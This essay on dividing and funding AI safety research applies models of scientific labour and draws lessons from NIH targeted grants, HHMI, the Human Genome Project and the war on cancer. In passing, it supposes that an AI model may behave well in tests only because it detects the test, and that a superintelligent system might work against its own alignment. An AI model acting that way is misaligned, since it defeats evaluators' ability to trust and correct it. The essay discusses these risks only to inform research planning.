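Suppose the probabilities are 60% and 40%, and *p* is 80%. If settling the question later is worth half as much as having been right from the start, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2, so people should divide. If a close deadline reduces the value of a late answer to a fifth, the left side falls to 0.16 and everyone should work on the more promising method, even though there is a 40% chance that it is the wrong one. Two people who agree on how promising every method is can therefore want different divisions if one expects very powerful AI in two years and the other in twenty. A close deadline also strengthens the case for sharing results quickly, because in Zollman's model the communities that share less are more reliable but slower.

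The models also assume that success is easy to recognise. Kitcher's chemists can tell when they have found the correct structure, and Weisberg and Muldoon's scientists always measure the height of a square correctly. Success can be harder to recognise in alignment research, where an AI model may behave well in a test only because it has detected the test.

Suppose 20 teams try 20 alignment methods, of which four work. All four pass the available test, but so do four of the other 16. Half of the apparent successes are then false, and a prize for the first success may well go to one of those. The field needs people to repeat and attack such results, but *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that rewarding only the first discoverer systematically discourages replication. Alexander and colleagues note that if someone instead wrongly reports that an approach is worthless, mavericks will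 avoid it for a very long time, because they stay away from explored ground.

The greatest difference between these models and AI safety is that some safety work can make things worse. In most of the models, the worst a researcher can do is waste effort. Kitcher notes an exception, in which too many observers disturb the animals they study, but he leaves it out of his formulas. A safety researcher might publish a method that mainly helps people build more powerful AI, and an advocate might help pass a bad law. The best number of people for such work could be lower than the current number, or even zero.

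Independent choice is also riskier when one group's mistake affects everyone. Suppose 20 groups discover the same dangerous result, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is 64%. If each group first had to get two others to agree, and their mistakes were all independent, the chance would fall to about 0.25%. It would fall less in practice, because people with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. The field could adopt a rule like this for dangerous publications while leaving researchers free to choose their own problems.

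## What happened when other sciences were steered

Kitcher's hypothetical chemists switch methods freely whenever another one offers better odds. Switching is harder for real scientists, because their equipment, skills and reputations are tied to one subject. Funders have still tried to get scientists to change subjects, and economists have measured what some of those attempts cost.

### The price of a new topic

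The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, lets most applicants choose their own subject. It has also issued targeted calls, which name a topic and reserve money for it. NIH staff told the economist Kyle Myers that they wrote these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", meaning areas where they had no active grants. Riggs hopes a plan for AI safety would lead funders to fill gaps in the same way.

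*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used the funding calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change research direction. It paired about 140,000 potential applicants with the calls, which produced roughly 20 million scientist-call pairs. Scientists applied in only about one in 1,800 of these pairs.

A program then scored how close each call was to the scientist's earlier papers. It gives every topic in a document a weight:

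weight = λ × √(1/*f*)

Here λ depends on how often the topic appears in the document, and *f* is how common it is in all documents. To compare two documents, the program multiplies their weights for each topic and adds the results. If one topic is 100 times rarer than another, it gets ten times the weight in each document, so a match on it counts 100 times as much. Two papers that both discuss dengue therefore get a higher similarity score than two that both discuss blood.

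Myers compared how much scientists' decisions to apply for funding depended on the money and on how close the topic was to their earlier work, allowing for the extra competition that larger sums attract. Moving a scientist one standard deviation further from earlier work took a fourfold increase in expected funding. One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be a close next project, and a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about as far away as the average scientist's next project. The virologist would need four times the expected funding to find the HIV-related project as attractive as the dengue one.

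Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier draft, which put the price at an extra $1 million a year. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that closeness to a call mattered much more than funding. Being in the top 1% for closeness had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. A 10% chance of a $500,000 grant is worth $50,000, and a funder could quadruple that by raising the chance to 40% without enlarging the grant.

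The estimate may be too high, because NIH aimed many of its funding calls at neglected subjects. If scientists avoid a subject because they find it dull or unpromising, the money has to make up for that as well as for the distance from their old work.

Even so, the published paper concludes that more productive scientists applied for the targeted calls, which may have more than made up for the extra cost. In the analysis with the most controls, winning either a targeted or an open grant raised the average impact factor of the journals a scientist published in by about 7%. Targeted applications were also more likely to involve human subjects (about 60%, compared with 38% of open ones).

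But the change of direction may not last. The advocacy group ACSH, summarising Myers's draft, reports that many researchers went back to their main interests once the grant ended. If AI safety researchers behave the same way, a single round of grants for enforcement would produce some useful papers, but few of the researchers would stay in the area.

Scientists who move to new topics may also do less influential work. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) reviews a study that found research has less impact the further scientists move from their past focus. The reviewer praised the data but thought that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the decline, and that the study paid too little attention to the benefits of moving. A paper on a neglected problem may get few citations because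 few people work on it, so a low citation count is a poor reason to avoid the problem.

Some of the costs Myers measured should be lower in AI safety. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas an interpretability researcher who moves to control can keep using the same computers. AI agents may also make it easier to learn an unfamiliar technical area. But moving from interpretability to treaty inspection is a much larger change than any step in the virologist's example, and the NIH data don't show what it would cost.

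If the draft's figure did apply, moving 50 researchers one small step would cost $50 million a year, or 2.7% of what funders expected to give to AI safety in 2026. The field could afford that, but it would probably get more from the same money by recruiting people already close to the work, such as former arms inspectors to work on enforcement.

### NIH moves from reserved money to a list of topics

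NIH has since cut back on targeted calls. It announced in *Introducing Highlighted Topics* (2025) that it would issue fewer highly specific calls and rely on broad ones, under which investigators propose their own projects. It now publishes a list of subjects that interest its institutes. The list had more than 30 entries in March 2026 (NIH, 2026).

The equivalent in AI safety would be a move from earmarked money to public priorities. *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?* is a critical account of the change by Ginexi, who spent 22 years developing NIH programmes. Under the old system, staff looked for gaps in the research NIH already funded, and outside scientists publicly debated and voted on proposed calls for applications. If NIH issued a call, it could convene a special panel to review the applications, so that researchers studying a rare disease competed with each other rather than with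 large fields such as cancer immunotherapy.

According to Ginexi, NIH posted 83% fewer funding calls in 2025 than in recent years, and the topics on its new list come without reserved money or special review panels. Ginexi also objects that political appointees now approve the list. Ginexi is clearly attached to the old system, but the description of what it provided is useful. Researchers can learn from a public list that a funder cares about a gap, but they may still have to compete with everyone else for money, and their reviewers may know little about the subject.

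It is too soon after the change to tell whether researchers will fill the gaps anyway. If they do, that would be better evidence for Riggs's fourth premise than any yet available from AI safety.

### Patient funding for scientists who choose their own topics

A funder can also pick good scientists and leave them alone for a long time. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, appoints people for several years instead of paying for particular projects. It tolerates early failure and lets its investigators change direction. A standard NIH grant pays for a specified project over a shorter period, and scientists must show results to renew it.

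*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. HHMI chooses people who are already doing very well, so comparing them with ordinary grant holders would have been unfair. The economists used each scientist's record to estimate the chance that HHMI would have appointed them, gave more weight to prize winners with a higher chance, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

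| Outcome | Estimated effect of HHMI support |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | 96% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's weakest earlier work | 35% more |

The rise in failures, which people often cite as a drawback of bolder research, was roughly proportional to the rise in papers, so a typical paper was no more likely to fail than before. The share of papers that were extremely successful rose by about 40%. The investigators also moved into new lines of work, although nobody had offered them money to study a particular topic.

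HHMI investigators got freedom and a long time horizon together, along with generous funding and a famous name on their applications and papers. The study therefore can't show whether a ten-year grant for a fixed project would work as well, or whether a free choice of topic would help someone with only one year of funding. The HHMI committee may also have noticed promise that the investigators' publication records didn't show, in which case some of the difference would have appeared without the award.

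Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate some of these factors by asking a nationally representative sample of academics about imaginary grants that varied at random. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Both longer and larger grants made them less concerned with speed. These effects were small, and researchers preferred more money to more time. Answers about imaginary grants are weaker evidence than what scientists do with real ones, but the finding about tenure matters for AI safety because most people at its nonprofits have no permanent job to return to. A three-year grant may not make them much bolder if they expect to be looking for work in the fourth year.

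A funder who wants to maintain rival approaches, which the models in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* support in some conditions, could fund a few proven researchers the way HHMI does. HHMI's results are much less useful for deciding what to do with hundreds of newcomers, because HHMI chose people with long records of original work, and AI safety is short of such people. HHMI also had no deadline. An extra discovery ten years after an appointment counts as a success in medicine, but in AI safety it could come too late to affect how companies build very powerful AI.

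The freedom HHMI gives its investigators also does little to fill jobs that bring no scientific credit. An investigator who can study anything is unlikely to choose to maintain an incident database.

### Spending compared with need

Researchers have also studied whether research money goes where the need is greatest. For US health research, a common measure of need is the disability-adjusted life year, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999) compared NIH funding for 29 conditions with several measures of their burden. Disability-adjusted life years predicted funding best, but they explained only 39% of the variation.

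Gillum and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, repeated the comparison with figures from 2006. By then an expert panel had advised NIH to give more weight to disease burden, but burden explained only 33% of the variation in funding. AIDS received far more money than its burden in the United States would predict, while depression, injuries and chronic lung disease received less. Coburn, in *Why researchers change direction*, notes a similar mismatch between funding and the global burden of disease.

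These gaps are real, but they don't prove that the money is in the wrong place. Suppose people lose ten million healthy years of life to one disease and one million to another. Funders who considered only burden would choose the first. But if the next $10 million of research could prevent either 0.01% of the first disease's burden or 1% of the second's, it would save 1,000 healthy years from the first disease or 10,000 from the second.

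Past success can also make an area look overfunded. Research helped turn HIV from a fatal infection into a treatable one, and Ginexi cites a 54% fall in the global AIDS death rate since 2010. As treatment reduces deaths, the research budget looks larger relative to the remaining burden. For injuries, safer roads may save more lives than another study would. A fair comparison would also include money from companies, charities and other governments.

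The best-known comparison for climate research has similar problems. Overland and Sovacool (2020), in *The misallocation of climate research funding*, searched 4.3 million grants from 333 funders, worth $1.3 trillion. They used a list of 9 climate terms for a low estimate and a list of 89 for a high one. Between 1990 and 2018, the natural and technical sciences received about $40 billion for climate research, compared with $4.6 billion for the social sciences and humanities.

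They then read a random sample of 1,500 climate-related social science grants to find those about mitigation, meaning the reduction of emissions. Social science research on mitigation received 0.12% of all research funding and 5.21% of climate research funding. People sometimes misquote the first figure as a share of climate research. The paper also gives a total of $393 million for this work, but that is only about 0.9% of the $44.6 billion it reports for climate research as a whole. The dollar figure is probably the unreliable one, because the two percentages are consistent if climate research receives about 2.3% of all research funding, which is close to the paper's low estimate.

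Overland and Sovacool argue that scientists understand the climate and the technology fairly well, and that the hard part is getting people and governments to act. Riggs makes almost the same argument about AI safety. Overland and Sovacool also answer the objection that natural science needs more money because it is more expensive. In their data, the average social science grant was slightly larger.

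But the title claims more than the data can support, and the paper concedes that its data cannot show exactly how funding should be distributed. The data cover only competitive grants, so they miss much of the research money in countries such as China, France and Germany. Extra money might also fund weak studies. An earlier review cited in the paper found that 29% of 4,444 energy studies had no research design at all. If voters or oil companies are blocking a carbon tax, better research on it may not change their minds.

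*A topography of climate change research* (Callaghan, Minx and Forster, 2020) mapped about 400,000 publications and found that social science made up a larger share of the research used in recent reports by the UN's climate panel than of the literature as a whole. The panel neglected technical work on solutions, especially in engineering and agriculture. This doesn't contradict the funding figures, which measure something different, but it weakens the general claim that climate science neglects society.

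AI safety funders have even less to compare their spending with than health funders, who can count deaths from lung disease. People who work on AI takeover have only estimates of how likely it is and which measures would prevent it. A small share for enforcement is a reason to ask what more money could achieve there. Overland and Sovacool want funders to publish their grants with standard labels for subject and discipline, so that others can see overlaps and gaps. This would help with that question, and AI safety funders could do it without agreeing on how to divide the money.

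### A plan for the genome and a war on cancer

The comparisons so far concern many separate grants. Governments have also organised whole fields around a single goal, with very different results.

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a budget of about $3 billion and 15 years to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Laboratories could already read DNA, but doing so was slow and expensive, so the planners first paid for maps of the chromosomes, practice on simpler organisms, and work on cheaper sequencing. They could then divide the genome among centres in several countries and measure progress in letters read and cost per letter. The centres agreed to publish new sequences within a day, so everyone could see what remained.

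The Human Genome Project finished in 2003, two years early and under budget. Its planners had rewritten their goals twice. After the private company Celera entered the race in 1998, the public project sped up its work and released a rough draft in 2000, so competition may explain part of its success. What counted as finished was also partly a choice, since the 2003 sequence covered about 92% of the genome and another group of scientists completed the rest only in 2022.

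President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. The National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled in those five years. But cancer is a large group of diseases, and scientists understood the causes of very few of them. Planners therefore couldn't divide the problem into parts that each laboratory could work on separately and know when it had finished.

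In *Progress against Cancer?*, Bailar and Smith (1986) found that the age-adjusted US death rate from cancer was still rising. They judged the long effort to improve treatment a qualified failure and wanted more work on prevention. The death rate peaked in 1991 and had fallen by about a third by 2022. The American Cancer Society attributes the fall to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment.

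The US Surgeon General had warned in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, seven years before the Act. Men's death rate from lung cancer kept rising until about 1990, partly because tumours take decades to develop and partly because millions of people continued to smoke while tobacco companies fought restrictions. What scientists already knew was enough to prevent many of these deaths. This closely parallels the deployment problem, and a plan that measured only laboratory progress would have missed these preventable deaths.

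It would still be unfair to call the war on cancer a failure of planning. The money trained many biologists and paid for discoveries about how cells grow, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the Act. Two cases that are famous for how they ended can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a detailed plan works better when people can describe the finished product, already have a rough method, and can divide the work into parts they can check.

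Wartime medicine fits the same pattern. Ginexi recounts that the US government used contracts during the Second World War to get solutions to specific military problems by a certain date. It made rapid progress on blood banking and on penicillin, which already existed but had to be produced in sufficient quantity. After the war, NIH converted the contracts into grants, which gave scientists more freedom to choose their own problems.

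### AI safety problems that suit a plan

| Effort | How people can tell it is finished | Method available at the start | Who might work against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | The sequence is complete and accurate enough | Yes, but slow and expensive | Nobody, though a company competed with it |
| War on cancer | No single test | For few cancers | Tobacco companies |
| Tracing AI chips | Inspectors find nearly all the chips in a realistic trial | In part | States and companies that want to hide chips |
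| Ready-made safeguards for small developers | Developers can install them, and they withstand attacks | Yes, for some kinds of misuse | People who want to misuse the models |
| Aligning superintelligent AI | No agreed test | No | Possibly the AI system itself |

Chip tracing and ready-made safeguards most resemble the genome project. A funder could specify what the tools must do, divide the work among several teams, and pay other teams to try to defeat the results. Unlike DNA, though, smugglers will change their methods once they learn how inspectors find chips. An inspection system therefore needs permanent staff, and it would become less effective if a plan disbanded the teams when the first version worked.

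Aligning superintelligent AI is more like cancer research in 1971. Researchers disagree about what the problem is and how they would know they had solved it. A plan could still coordinate smaller parts of the work, such as shared test models or computing for several rival teams. Giving each theory of alignment a fixed share of the effort would be much harder to defend, because nobody can yet say which theories will still look sensible in five years.

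Getting companies and governments to adopt safety measures falls between these cases. Campaigners can count how many developers have installed a safeguard, just as health officials can count smokers, but they can't divide the work of persuasion as neatly as scientists divided the genome. Reducing smoking took taxes, advertising bans, lawsuits and decades of public argument. An AI safety plan that funded research on adoption, but not the people who do this kind of work, would repeat the mistake of treating a political problem as a lack of research.
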